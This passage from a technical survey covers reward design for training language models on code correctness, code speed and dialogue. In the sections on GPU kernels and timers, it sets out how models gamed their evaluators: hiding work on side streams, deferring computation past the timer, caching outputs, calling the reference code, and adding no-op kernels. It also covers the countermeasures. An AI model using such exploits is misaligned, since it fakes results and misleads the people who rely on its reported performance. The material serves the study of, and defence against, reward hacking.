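A test result arrives only after the whole program is finished, so several groups have followed *CodeRL*'s critic with learned models that score single lines or steps. *RM -RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these, PRLCoder, which alters lines of working programs, checks the altered versions with a compiler, and labels each line accordingly. A reward model trained on these labels then scores new code line by line. Adding its scores to the usual test reward improved results, especially on complex tasks. Another system, StepCoder, works without such a model by leaving out of the update any code that the tests never executed, since the result can't depend on it.

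Learned models can also replace execution. Bruches and colleagues trained one to read a program and a new test, and to predict whether the test would run, whether it would reach code that existing tests missed, and whether it would catch deliberately planted bugs. Its average F1 score was 0.69, where 1 is perfect and both missed cases and false alarms lower the score. That may be good enough to filter tests before running them, but using the predictions as a training reward would add a new source of errors, which a policy might learn to trigger.

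### Training the test writer too

Since good tests are scarce, several groups train a model to write them. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced CURE, a method that trains one model to write both programs and tests. For each problem, the model writes a batch of each, and the system runs every program against every generated test and a few trusted tests that came with the problem. Each program's reward is the number of trusted tests it passes, and a program counts as correct if it passes all of them.

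The reward for a generated test depends on how well it separates correct programs from wrong ones. If every correct program passes the test, the reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it. If any correct program fails the test, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it. In the first section's table, one of the four prime functions is correct. A test asserting that 25 is not prime gets +2, because two wrong programs fail it: the one that stops one divisor early and the one that accepts every odd number. A test asserting that 13 is prime gets 0, because all four programs pass. A mistaken test asserting that 91 is prime gets −1, because the correct program fails it and the program that accepts every odd number passes. Rewarding tests only for being passed by correct programs would have encouraged trivial ones like the test for 13.

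This reward comes from a short calculation. Let p be the probability that a generated test is right. A correct program passes right tests and fails mistaken ones, so it passes a share p of all tests. Suppose a wrong program passes right tests with probability q and mistaken ones with probability w. The gap between the two programs is then

μ = p − [pq + (1 − p)w] = p(1 − q) − (1 − p)w.

μ is the quantity J from the previous section, 1 − a − b, for a single generated test. Wang and colleagues prove that if μ is positive, a correct program will almost certainly pass more tests than a wrong one, given enough tests. They report that training on 4,500 problems made models with 7 and 14 billion parameters 5.3% more accurate at writing code. Accuracy rose by 9.0% when the models wrote many programs and kept the one that passed the most of their own tests.

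But μ describes a typical wrong program, and some are much harder to catch. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the smallest light radius with which a row of lanterns lights a whole street. CURE's programs often checked the right end of the street and the gaps between lanterns, but not the left end. On a street of length 10 with lanterns at 8 and 9, the answer is 8, but the faulty program returns 1. It still passes all the public tests. For such a program, q is close to 1. If q is 0.99 and p is 0.8, μ is negative when the program passes more than 4% of mistaken tests, and writing more tests then makes matters worse.

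Tang and colleagues blame the fact that CURE's test writer sees only the problem description. In their system, the test writer reads the program and looks for inputs that break it, and a second role repairs the program. In the first round, a repair earns a reward only if it fixes the failing test without breaking any test that the program passed before. A version with seven billion parameters solved an average of 34.7% of problems across four benchmarks, compared with roughly 23–25% for the baselines built on the same model.

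A model that writes tests for its own code, and can read that code while doing so, can earn easy rewards as a programmer by making the tests trivial. These rewards may outweigh what it loses as a tester. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains two separate models with opposite goals. The programmer earns more by passing tests, and the tester by writing valid tests that the programmer fails. Training also uses a record of past failures, the "Mistake Book", so that old bugs are not dropped. The programmer matched or outperformed models trained on human-written tests.

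All of these methods rely on a trusted source of correctness that the models being trained do not produce. CURE uses its supplied tests to decide which programs are correct, while the other two systems check each test's expected answer against a reference solution. Without that check, a test writer rewarded when programs fail could write tests that expect wrong answers. Wang, Yang and colleagues also trained another model with tests from their finished model as the only reward, and report gains comparable to those from trusted tests. However, the finished model had itself been trained using trusted tests.

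### Judging a web page by using it

Some software has no useful list of expected outputs. A web page can run without errors and still have a menu that doesn't open or unreadable text. For such tasks, *The Verification Horizon* describes a judge model that scores screenshots and source code against a checklist averaging about 26 items. Its ranking of eight models had a correlation of 0.81 to 0.91 with the human ranking, but its choices matched human choices in only 34–41% of comparisons between two pages. These comparisons matter more for training because GRPO ranks attempts at the same task.

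A screenshot also can't show what happens when someone clicks a button. The Qwen team therefore built a second judge that operates the page:

1. A planning model reads the task and the page's structure and writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking, scrolling and filling in a form.
2. Software carries out the actions in a real browser and records the screen and any changes in the page.
3. A judge model scores frames from the recording, together with the source code, against the checklist.

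The planner writes the whole list in advance because a model that chose each action after seeing the last result would cost more and could compound its mistakes. However, this means the planner can't react to surprises.

In reinforcement learning, policies trained on the static judges wrote longer and longer styling and script code, which raised their scores. With the interactive judge, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher. In a separate experiment, the team had a model attempt each task four times and trained it to imitate the attempts the interactive judge preferred. The model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. The interactive judge still reads the source code and works from a checklist, so it removes one known exploit but may have others. The benchmarks are the company's own, although the human evaluation doesn't depend on the judge that supplied the reward.

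### When the benchmark is another test suite

Most of the experiments on code had no such human check and used tests for both training and evaluation. Evaluating on new problems can show that a policy has memorised particular answers. It can't reveal a habit that works on test suites in general, such as handling common inputs and ignoring rare ones, because that habit would raise the benchmark score along with the training reward.

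HumanEval+ contains the same 164 problems as HumanEval with many more tests for unusual inputs, so it can catch some wrong programs that pass HumanEval. In the study by Ouyang and colleagues, the execution reward increased the number of problems that Qwen2.5-Coder solved from 145 to 150 on HumanEval and from 138 to 140 on HumanEval+. The syntax reward raised the HumanEval count by two but lowered the HumanEval+ count by four. These differences are too small to draw firm conclusions from single runs, and HumanEval+ can still miss errors because its tests don't cover every input.

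The choice of measure also affects the comparison between binary and pass-rate rewards. Li and colleagues used pass@1, which is the average binary reward on new problems, so they judged both rewards by what the binary one directly maximises. This is reasonable for contest problems, where a program fails if it gives one wrong answer. But a programmer who plans to finish the job by hand might prefer a nearly correct program to one that is mostly wrong, and both score zero on pass@1.

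## Training experiments that reward faster code

In 2023 Google DeepMind presented AlphaDev, a reinforcement learning system that built short sorting routines one machine instruction at a time. Its reward depended on both correctness and speed, and some of its routines went into a standard C++ library. AlphaDev worked on a few tiny programs and was not a language model. Training a language model to write fast code means timing many thousands of unfamiliar programs, some of them wrong, and running times vary much more from run to run than test results do.

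Rewarding test results alone doesn't seem to produce fast code. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on contest problems with an ordinary correctness reward. Between updates 1,000 and 10,000, the share of correct programs rose from 49.2% to 54.8%, but the share that were both correct and ranked in the faster half of human solutions fell from 22.2% to 21.1%.

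### From a stopwatch to a reward

Suppose a reference program takes 2.0 seconds and the policy writes three programs for the same task. The table shows their speedups, with and without a correctness gate, and the resulting GRPO advantages.

| Program | Time | Reward, no gate | Advantage, no gate | Reward, gate | Advantage, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.0 s | 2 | −0.65 | 2 | +1.22 |
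| Right | 2.0 s | 1 | −0.76 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0.1 s | 20 | +1.41 | 0 | −1.22 |

Without the gate, training makes the wrong program more likely and both right ones less likely.

Measured run times are noisy because other jobs use the same machine and the processor's clock speed changes with its temperature. Chambon and colleagues cite an earlier study that measured a spurious 1.91-fold speedup on identical code. The first few runs also tend to be slow because the machine is still loading the program and filling its caches (small stores of fast memory). Evaluators therefore run a program several times as a warm-up, then time it repeatedly and take the mean or median.

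Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, took more care when timing programs for graphics processors (GPUs). They gave each program a GPU to itself for 30 minutes and alternated it with the reference in random order, so that neither always benefited from a warm cache. They divided the measured speedups into seven batches, discarded the evaluation if the batch averages varied too much, and otherwise took the median of those averages. They accepted a speedup above 3×, or more than double the previous best, only if a second GPU reproduced it to within 10%. These checks take a lot of GPU time, and most groups do much less.

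### Where to put the time pressure

Chambon and colleagues studied which ways of using measured runtime give a policy a useful training signal. They started from 12,275 contest problems, but the tests took only 0.088 seconds on average, so a disturbance of a few hundredths of a second could change which program looked faster. They generated 352,740 tests with larger inputs and kept 1,302 problems on which human solutions differed clearly in speed.

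They also had to move the timing to separate machines, because on the computers running the training, an unchanged program's rank among human solutions shifted by 41 percentage points on average.

Time pressure can enter at three points:

- **Before execution**, the verifier selects the tests. For example, it keeps large tests only if human solutions average less than 2 seconds on them.
- **During execution**, the verifier stops a program that exceeds a time limit.
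- **After execution**, the verifier compares the program's recorded times with those of human solutions and rewards it if it ranks high enough.

The table gives results for the seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on 302 new problems. "Fastest half" means a program was correct and ranked in the faster half of human solutions.

| Reward | Correct | Fastest half | Fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, original tests | 43.5% | 18.0% | 7.7% |
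| Correctness, with added tests | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% |
| Correctness, then shorter average time | 43.1% | 21.7% | 10.9% |
| Before: tests averaging under 0.1 s | 46.7% | 20.2% | 9.2% |
| Before: tests averaging under 2 s | 46.9% | 29.2% | 17.4% |
| During: 2 s limit | 46.6% | 22.1% | 10.6% |
| During: 0.5 s limit | 47.3% | 29.4% | 17.5% |
| After: rank in the top 30% | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% |

The obvious approach is to give more reward for a shorter average runtime. Compared with correctness training on the same tests, this raised the share of programs in the fastest half by about one point but lowered correctness by almost four points. Each of the three families of rewards includes a version that did much better. Most of the versions that failed were too lenient. When all the tests are short or the time limit is 2 seconds, slow programs also pass, so speed hardly affects the reward.

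One rule, which set a separate limit for each test from human times on that test, was too strict. So many groups contained no successful program that the team stopped these runs after 5,000 updates. By then, the version based on the fastest 30% of human times had reached 31.0% correct and 10.8% in the fastest 30%, compared with 40.9% and 16.1% for the ranking reward. Ranking uses the average over all tests, so one unlucky measurement probably matters less.

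Because each training run occupied dozens of GPUs for a day or more, the team first screened the rewards with a simulator that replaced the policy's programs with human solutions of known speed. They used it to check whether better solutions reliably received higher rewards. A reward's performance on this check predicted the trained model's speed results, with rank correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8.

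### Combining speed with correctness

The same team also tried different ways of combining the two measurements into one number, using rank against human solutions as the measure of speed.

| Reward | Correct | Fastest half | Fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing: correct and in the top 30% | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% |
| Gate, then continuous credit for rank | 47.6% | 24.3% | 12.7% |
| Correctness and speed added together | 35.8% | 25.4% | 15.1% |
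| Speed alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the reward measured only speed, the policy stopped writing correct programs, as the worked example suggests. Adding the speed and correctness scores together lets a fast, wrong program keep its credit for speed, and correctness fell by about ten points. Chambon and colleagues report a similar problem in Afterburner, an earlier system that also added its rewards. Its share of solutions slower than every human reference rose from 0.33% to 7.33%.

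More surprisingly, continuous credit did worse than a single threshold, even though it distinguishes between programs that the threshold treats alike. The team thinks much of the extra detail is timing noise, which a threshold filters out before the update. The evaluation also counts programs that pass a threshold, which may favor a threshold reward.

For the same reason, the team didn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. If four programs are equally fast but a disturbance slightly slows one of them, dividing makes the resulting advantages as large as those from a real difference in speed.

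The gains carried over to CWM, a 32-billion-parameter model from Meta. Compared with ordinary correctness training, the ranking reward raised the share of its programs in the fastest half from 30.7% to 50.4%, with correctness almost unchanged at about 70%. Repeated runs of the same recipe varied by only a point or two. On LiveCodeBench, the ranking-trained version's typical passing program was faster than the correctness-trained version's in 82.9% of comparisons, but the share of correct programs fell from 56.4% to 53.9%.

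### Speedups on unlike tasks

A speedup of 2 is excellent on a task where experts manage 2.1 and poor on one where they manage 50. Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, argue that raw speedups are therefore an unstable reward for a mixture of tasks. Their alternative uses two known programs for each task, a plain baseline and an expert's version, and measures how much of the gap between them the new program closes:

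gap closed = (baseline time − new time) / (baseline time − expert time),

limited to the range from 0 to 1. A program earns another 0.16 for beating the baseline and 0.10 for matching the expert. Failed programs get between −0.05, for a reply with no code in it, and 0.10, for code that runs but gives a wrong answer. Every correct program gets at least 0.15.

GRPO weakens part of the argument. It compares only attempts at the same task and usually divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying every reward on a task by ten changes nothing. The reward formula still affects the advantages within a group. Suppose the baseline takes 2.0 seconds and the expert's program takes 0.04, and that one attempt gives a wrong answer, one takes 1.0 second and one matches the expert. With gated speedups of 0, 2 and 50, the middle program gets an advantage of −0.66, almost as bad as the wrong one's −0.75.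 RLPF instead rewards the share of the gap between baseline and expert that a program closes. The middle program closes 51% of it, so its advantage is about zero. RLPF also caps the reward at 1, so an impossibly fast time earns no more than matching the expert.

Jing and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 1,413 tasks in six programming languages and evaluated it on 306 others.

| Reward | Correct | Faster than baseline | Matches expert |
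|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 11.1% | 8.2% | 5.6% |
| Correctness only | 50.0% | 31.7% | 16.3% |
| Running time only | 37.9% | 31.7% | 17.6% |
| RLPF | 54.6% | 46.4% | 25.8% |

These are single runs, and chance appears to have played a large part. Removing only the 0.10 bonus for matching the expert cut the share of correct programs from 54.6% to 39.9%, a suspiciously large drop for such a small change. The training runs also timed each program only once. On a separate benchmark, the trained model's programs ran 3.9% faster than the starting model's on problems that both solved. Measuring the gap plausibly helps, but this experiment doesn't establish how much.

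### Training models to write GPU kernels

A kernel is a small program that runs on a GPU, for example to multiply two matrices. AI companies spend heavily on GPU time and few programmers can write fast kernels, so researchers have pursued speed rewards most eagerly for kernels. Many use KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks. In each task, the model is given a working program in PyTorch, a machine learning library, and must write a faster equivalent.

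Li, Wang and colleagues trained CUDA-L1 to write faster kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming GPUs. They first trained the model to imitate working kernels, including its own, and then applied GRPO with the speedup as the reward. In this last stage, the prompt contained two earlier kernels with their speedups, and the model had to analyse why one was faster before writing a new one. This let it use the measurements directly as well as through updates to its parameters. The full method reached a mean speedup of 3.12, compared with 2.41 for plain GRPO without these comparisons.

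In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ-32B to revise its kernels over several turns. A correct kernel scores 0.3 plus its speedup, and a wrong one scores 0. Each turn's reward is its own score plus 0.4 times the next turn's score, 0.16 times the one after that, and so on. If three turns score 0, 1.3 and 2.3, the first turn's reward is 0.52 + 0.37 = 0.89, even though its kernel was wrong. This encourages the model to try risky designs that it can repair later. When the team rewarded kernels just for compiling, the model learned to write kernels that compiled but were otherwise wrong.

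Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, applied reinforcement learning to OpenAI's GPT-5. A wrong kernel gets 0, and a correct one gets

reward = 1 / (1 + e^(0.8 − speedup)).

The reward on this curve starts at 0.31 for a correct but extremely slow kernel, reaches 0.55 at a speedup of 1 and levels off near 1. Raising the speedup from 5 to 20 adds less than 0.02 to the reward, so a model gains little from extreme speedups, whether real or faked.

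| Run | Correct, before and after | Speedup, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA-L1 | 247 and 249 of 250 tasks | mean 1.36 and 3.12 |
| Kevin | 56% and 82% | mean 0.53 and 1.10 |
| GPT-5 | 43.7% and 77.0% | geometric mean 0.73 and 0.81 |

The rows aren't comparable. Kevin's figures are the best of 16 attempts of eight turns each, while GPT-5 had a single attempt. CUDA-L1 and Kevin were compared with ordinary PyTorch, and GPT-5 with PyTorch's optimizing compiler, which is harder to beat. The share of tasks on which GPT-5 beat that compiler rose from 14.8% to 21.8%. Its gains were mostly in correctness, as the design of its reward would suggest.

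CUDA-L1's mean speedup of 3.12 also overstates its typical result. The median was 1.42, and the single best kernel, with a speedup of 120, contributes 0.48 of the mean. Some of the large speedups come from real optimizations. One task multiplies a diagonal matrix by another matrix, and the reference code uses a full matrix multiplication. CUDA-L1 replaced this with one multiplication per output entry, which ran 64 times faster. But the training runs also used KernelBench tasks, so the results show how well the method optimizes those tasks and are weaker evidence of how well it would optimize new ones.

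### Work that the timer missed

An early version of CUDA-L1 reported an overall speedup of 18, and most of it was false. A GPU takes its work from queues called streams, and KernelBench's timer watched only the main one. The exploit worked as follows:

1. The timer marks the start on the main stream.
2. The generated program places the real computation on a second stream.
3. The main stream has nothing left to do, so the timer marks the end almost at once.
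4. The evaluator waits for the GPU to finish everything and then checks the answer, which is correct.

Li, Wang and colleagues found this trick in 82 of 250 generated programs. The correctness check can't catch it because the programs' output is correct. Repeating the measurement or switching to another GPU doesn't help either, because the timing error is the same every time. The team fixed the problem by making the timer wait for all streams to finish before it marked the end.

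Another trick was to delay the multiplication until after the timer had stopped. The program returned an object that looked like a matrix but held only the two inputs and instructions for multiplying them. The multiplication ran when the evaluator compared the answer with the reference. Users on GitHub spotted this, and the evaluator now requires an ordinary block of numbers already stored in memory.

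Some programs stored their outputs and returned them when a new input appeared at the same memory address. The new input contained different numbers, so the stored output should have failed the correctness check, but the check allows small numerical differences and a few stored outputs were close enough to pass. Other programs reduced the size of the problem, for example by processing a smaller batch of data than the task specified.

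Baronio and colleagues found a flaw of this kind in KernelBench before it affected their training. The evaluator ran the reference first, and the new kernel then received the same memory for its output, with the correct answer still in it. A kernel that computed only part of the result would pass, so they changed the evaluator to run the new kernel first.

### Calling the reference program

The simplest way for a model to match the reference program is to run that program. Early in the Kevin project, the policy often copied the PyTorch program into its answer, or wrote a broken kernel with an instruction to fall back on PyTorch if it failed. The output was correct and the timing accurate, but the answer contained no new working kernel. Under Kevin's formula, such an answer has a speedup of 1 and scores 1.3, while a correct new kernel that runs at half PyTorch's speed scores 0.8.

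Baronio and colleagues often saw reward hacking in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that could rarely write a correct kernel. They argue that hacks spread when a task is too hard for the model, because the hacked programs are the only ones that earn a positive reward. GRPO then reinforces the hacks strongly, because it gives an especially large advantage to a lone success in a group of samples.

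The team switched to the stronger QwQ-32B, which reduced the problem but didn't end it. On tasks that combine several operations, the new model wrote kernels for the easy ones and left the compute-heavy one to PyTorch. They then gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's own operations or contained a fallback.

Weakness can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 did similar things. Tehrani and colleagues list six kinds of hack:

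- calling the reference operation directly
- passing its result through a kernel that only copies it
- using kernels that add zero or multiply by one
- running a kernel and ignoring its output
- putting the kernel behind a condition that is never true
- defining a kernel and never calling it

A capable model can also learn an exploit if it gets a higher reward than legitimate code, and few legitimate kernels could match the reward from the stream trick. Tehrani and colleagues first run a program that checks whether the answer's main code ever reaches a kernel. A kernel that merely copies its input passes this check, so GPT-5 then judges the code, checking for all six kinds of exploit.

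### Sakana's retracted speedups

The best-known case of false speedups did not involve training a model. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced its AI CUDA Engineer, which used existing language models to write kernels and improved them by evolutionary search. Sakana claimed that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch's. According to the AI research newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that they were bogus.

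Sakana conceded that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, as well as other loopholes in the benchmark's tasks. It apologised and said it was revising its paper and results. Hackster.io reproduced the statement in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) published a follow-up that September, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. It gives examples of kernels that pass KernelBench's checks with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times, and introduces a stricter evaluator called robust-kbench.

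The original archive of about 30,000 kernels is still in use. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) used it for a comparison on 59 problems. For each problem, the paper took the fastest kernel listed as correct, moving to the next fastest whenever a review found that a kernel gamed the evaluation or only called PyTorch.

### Closing the loopholes

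Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) built *SOL-ExecBench*, Nvidia's benchmark of 235 kernel problems, with such exploits in mind. They had language-model agents attempt the problems and rejected 589 submissions (14.5%) for gaming the evaluation. The table shows the four most common exploits and the main defence against each.

| Exploit | Share of submissions | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating with less precise numbers than the task requires | 6.4% | Smaller permitted errors |
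| Replacing the timing functions with false ones | 3.3% | Checking that the functions are still at their original memory addresses |
| Hiding work on another stream | 2.5% | Banning extra streams |
| Storing results and returning them later | 1.6% | Copying the inputs to a new address before every run |

Reducing precision, the first exploit, is a borderline case because engineers often do it deliberately. Lin and colleagues allow it when the result stays within the permitted error. The evaluator also holds the GPU's clock speed fixed and empties its cache before each timed run. A judge model reads every submission first, and people review any kernel that might become a new baseline.

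The ban on using several streams also penalises legitimate programs that run faster that way. The team accepts this because the large kernels in language models gain little from extra streams.

CUDA-L1 applies defences against cheating to the reward as well as the evaluator. When a reward jumps sharply, a second model checks the code for cheating, using the three most similar known hacks as references. The training procedure also limits each advantage to 1.5 standard deviations so that no single program can dominate an update, whether or not it cheats.

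All these checks look for known tricks. SOL-ExecBench adds one that doesn't depend on knowing how the cheat works. A GPU can perform only so many operations per second and move only so many bytes, so a task has a minimum time:

minimum time = the larger of (operations / operations per second) and (bytes moved / bytes per second).

In one of the benchmark's problems, the GPU has to move about 126 megabytes of data and perform about 54 billion operations. Moving the data takes about 0.016 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.06, so the kernel should take at least 0.06 milliseconds. If the timer shows 0.01 milliseconds, the measurement, the calculated limit or the kernel is wrong.

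The check catches only extreme cases. Lin and colleagues found legitimate kernels that were ten times faster than PyTorch but still more than ten times slower than the hardware allows, so a fake 50-fold speedup on such a task would look physically possible. The calculated minimum time can also be too high, because the software uses the sizes of the matrices but not their values. For the diagonal-matrix task, it would probably count a full matrix multiplication and flag CUDA-L1's 64-fold speedup as impossible. Lin and colleagues therefore treat a time below the minimum as a reason to inspect both the kernel and the calculation.

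## Training experiments that reward better conversation

A stopwatch can't measure the quality of a conversation, so researchers first tried to capture it in formulas.

### Early formulas for a good conversation

In 1997 Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed a way to predict how satisfied people would be with telephone systems that, for example, look up trains. The prediction rises with success at the task and falls with the costs of the conversation:

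predicted satisfaction = α × N(κ) − w₁ × N(c₁) − w₂ × N(c₂) − …

Here κ (kappa) measures how often the system and the caller end up with the right facts, such as the departure city. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Each c measures a drawback of the conversation, such as the number of turns or the number of remarks spent clearing up misunderstandings. N puts all the quantities on one scale by converting each to standard deviations from its mean. The weights come from a regression on satisfaction surveys, and developers can then use them to score new conversations without surveying the callers.

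Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data on two train-timetable systems. One got more of the facts right (an average κ of 0.83, against 0.66) but needed 27 repair remarks per conversation, against 10. The regression gave κ a weight of 0.40 and repairs, which lowered the score, a weight of 0.78, so the more accurate system scored −0.44 and the other +0.44. Training on this formula could therefore reward a system for getting more facts wrong if it also needed fewer repairs.

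The formula also gives equal credit for finding a slow train and an express. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that the formula's predictions transferred better to some systems than to others and that the formula couldn't distinguish between groups of users. According to *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), researchers now use it mainly as a baseline because modern chatbots are too complex for it.

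Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, used hand-written formulas to train a chatbot. Chatbots of the time answered "I don't know" to almost anything. The team had two copies of a model talk to each other for up to five turns and scored each turn on three qualities:

- **Ease of answering** is high if the turn is unlikely to draw one of eight dull responses, such as "I have no idea".
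- **New information** is the negative logarithm of the similarity between a speaker's consecutive turns. Identical turns score 0, and turns with a similarity of 0.1 score 2.3.
- **Coherence** is high if the turn is probable given the conversation and the previous message is probable given the turn. A reply that fits any message does badly on the latter.

Coherence made up half of the reward, and the other two components made up a quarter each. Human judges compared the trained model with a baseline that chose replies for coherence alone. They slightly preferred the trained model on single replies (40% to 36%, with the rest tied) and strongly preferred it on whole simulated conversations (72% to 12%).

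The new model tended to end its turns with a question, which made them easy to answer. Some conversations also repeated themselves, with each speaker asking the other's name, then age, then name again. The reward formula didn't penalise this because it compared each turn only with the same speaker's previous one. Li and colleagues concluded that no hand-written reward could cover everything that matters in a conversation and that ideally people would supply the rewards.

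*Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes chatbots whose reward included two automatic measures of users' reactions: their laughter and the sentiment of their messages, which a model estimated by predicting which of 64 emojis suited the text. Both measures correlated with users' votes.

### Turning choices into a score

To train a reward model, developers ask raters which of two replies to the same message is better, then train the network to give scores that explain the choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons:

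probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B))).

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the formula gives a 73% chance that the rater chooses A. It uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 12.0 and 11.0 also give 73%.

The network starts with arbitrary scores. For each recorded choice, training reduces a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that choice. If the network scores A at 2.0 and B at 1.0, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. Training changes the scores more if the rater picked B, because the network had rated that choice less probable.

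The formula assumes that one score per reply is enough. Suppose 73% of the raters judging the square-root explanation are beginners who want a worked example, and 27% are professionals who want one line. The network learns a gap of 1.0, the same as if everyone mildly preferred the long answer. A policy that maximises the score will give everyone the long answer, unless the message indicates whether the user is a beginner or a professional.

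Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate network. It defines a reply's score as

β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model),

puts these scores into the Bradley–Terry formula, and adjusts the policy until it explains the raters' choices. The constant β controls how strongly a change in probability counts. In its basic form, DPO trains on a fixed collection of pairs, so the policy doesn't explore and can't discover new ways to raise a score during training. Several of the experiments below use it or a relative of it.

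### Judge models and rubrics

With a judge model, the developer writes the criteria instead of collecting choices. A rubric for the square-root question might award two points for explaining that divisors come in pairs and one for a worked example, and deduct three for any false statement. The criteria are easy to inspect and change, but a quality that the rubric omits earns no points, and the judge may misapply the criteria.

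*PEER* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a judge model accepts wrong reasoning in emotional support. Before replying to a person in distress, the model being judged identifies the problem, infers the person's emotions from the text and sometimes a photograph of their face, and picks a strategy. Human annotators marked each step as right or wrong. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, caught only 6% of the wrongly identified problems, 4% of the wrong emotional readings and 11% of the wrong strategies. A judge trained on the annotations caught 67%, 30% and 43%. The trained judge still accepted 70% of the wrong emotional readings, a false positive rate far higher than that of most test suites.

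The trained judge supplied the reward for GRPO. Each correct step earned 0.5, a reply at least as good as the reference earned 0.5, and including all the required parts earned 1. The reply, which is the only part the distressed person would read, therefore accounted for one sixth of the maximum reward. The point for format stops affecting training once every attempt in a group earns it, because GRPO scores each attempt relative to the others in its group.

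Late in training, the replies became repetitive. Wang and colleagues responded by dividing each reward by

(1 + τ × similarity to the other attempts) × (1 + τ × similarity to earlier messages).

The factor τ is close to 1 for long replies and close to 0 for short ones, so the policy can still produce greetings such as "hello". A long reply with a reward of 3 and similarities of 0.5 and 0.2 has its reward reduced to 1.67.

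The table shows results from two benchmarks. In one, judge models score conversations from 0 to 100 on qualities such as empathy and diversity. In the other, a language model plays a distressed person and reports a mood score, and the conversation fails if the score drops below 10.

| Model | Judges' average | Diversity | Final mood | Failed conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model (Qwen3-VL-8B) | 84.2 | 77.4 | 72.5 | 16.5% |
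| After imitating sample replies | 74.0 | 62.6 | 26.0 | 47.5% |
| Then reinforcement learning | 86.6 | 67.9 | 73.5 | 13.5% |
| The same, with the repetition penalty | 88.9 | 78.5 | 85.1 | 4.5% |

The imitation stage badly damaged the model, and reinforcement learning with the plain reward did little more than repair it, so the large gain over the second row is misleading. The improvement in mood over the starting model came mostly with the repetition penalty. The gain in the judges' average over the starting model was not statistically significant, and the safety score fell from 98.8 to 91.6. GPT-4o wrote candidate replies for the training data, helped to judge the results and played some of the distressed people, so the scores may partly reflect its biases.

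### Several rewards for one voice

A spoken reply can make sense but be mumbled or convey the wrong emotion. In *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026) started from telephone conversations and built a separate set of preference pairs for each of four qualities. A judge model rated what the replies said. Automatic tools measured how natural the speech sounded, how accurately a speech recogniser transcribed it, and how closely its emotion matched a human speaker's. For the three speech qualities, both recordings in a pair contained the same words, so the model couldn't be rewarded for changing the text instead of improving the speech.

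The team used DPO to train models on single qualities and on mixtures of them, with about 166,000 preference pairs in all. The second row of the table combines results from four models, each trained on the quality in its column.

| Training | Judge's score (of 10) | Naturalness | Misheard words | Emotion rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.18 | 2.16 | 6.1% | 2.29 |
| One quality at a time | 6.33 | 3.06 | 3.3% | 1.98 |
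| All except emotion | 6.29 | 2.85 | 1.0% | – |
| All four | 6.33 | 2.85 | 1.7% | 3.00 |

Training on the mixture kept most of the gains and made the speech clearer than training on clarity alone. But the emotional match became worse than before training, even though the mixture included pairs that rewarded it. Arora and colleagues suspect that the judge model favored safe, generic replies, which leave little emotion to express. Emotion also had the fewest pairs, 21,600 compared with 61,000 for clarity, and the team pooled the pairs without rebalancing them.

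The judge's score rose only slightly, and most of the rise probably comes from fewer bad replies. The share of replies scoring below 5 fell from 10.2% to 7.1% when the team trained on content alone. No people rated the results, and the judge that scored them was a smaller model from the same family as the judge that chose the training pairs.

### Why a one-turn reward discourages questions

All of these rewards score one reply at a time, so they can favor guessing over asking when a request is unclear. Suppose a user asks for a function that lists the primes up to n, and 60% of such users want n included. A policy that always includes n passes the tests for those users, for an average reward of 0.6. A reply that asks the user which version is right contains no code and scores 0. If the reward is instead computed one turn later, after the user has answered and the policy has written a correct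 program, asking scores 1, minus perhaps 0.1 for the user's extra effort.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case in which a user wanted a function to split a text file into words. An ordinary model wrote one that also converted the text to lower case and removed common words, which the user had not requested. The paper's trained model first asked about the user's preferences. A judge scoring the replies for helpfulness preferred the wrong program because it looked more complete, and a reward based on tests gave both replies zero. Only a reward that took the next two or three turns into account clearly favored the question.

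To compute that reward, Wu and colleagues use a user simulator. GPT-4o-mini receives a hidden goal, such as a coding problem, and plays a user who wants to reach it. For each candidate reply, the system simulates several ways the conversation could continue and averages

success at the task + a judge's score for engagement − a penalty for length.

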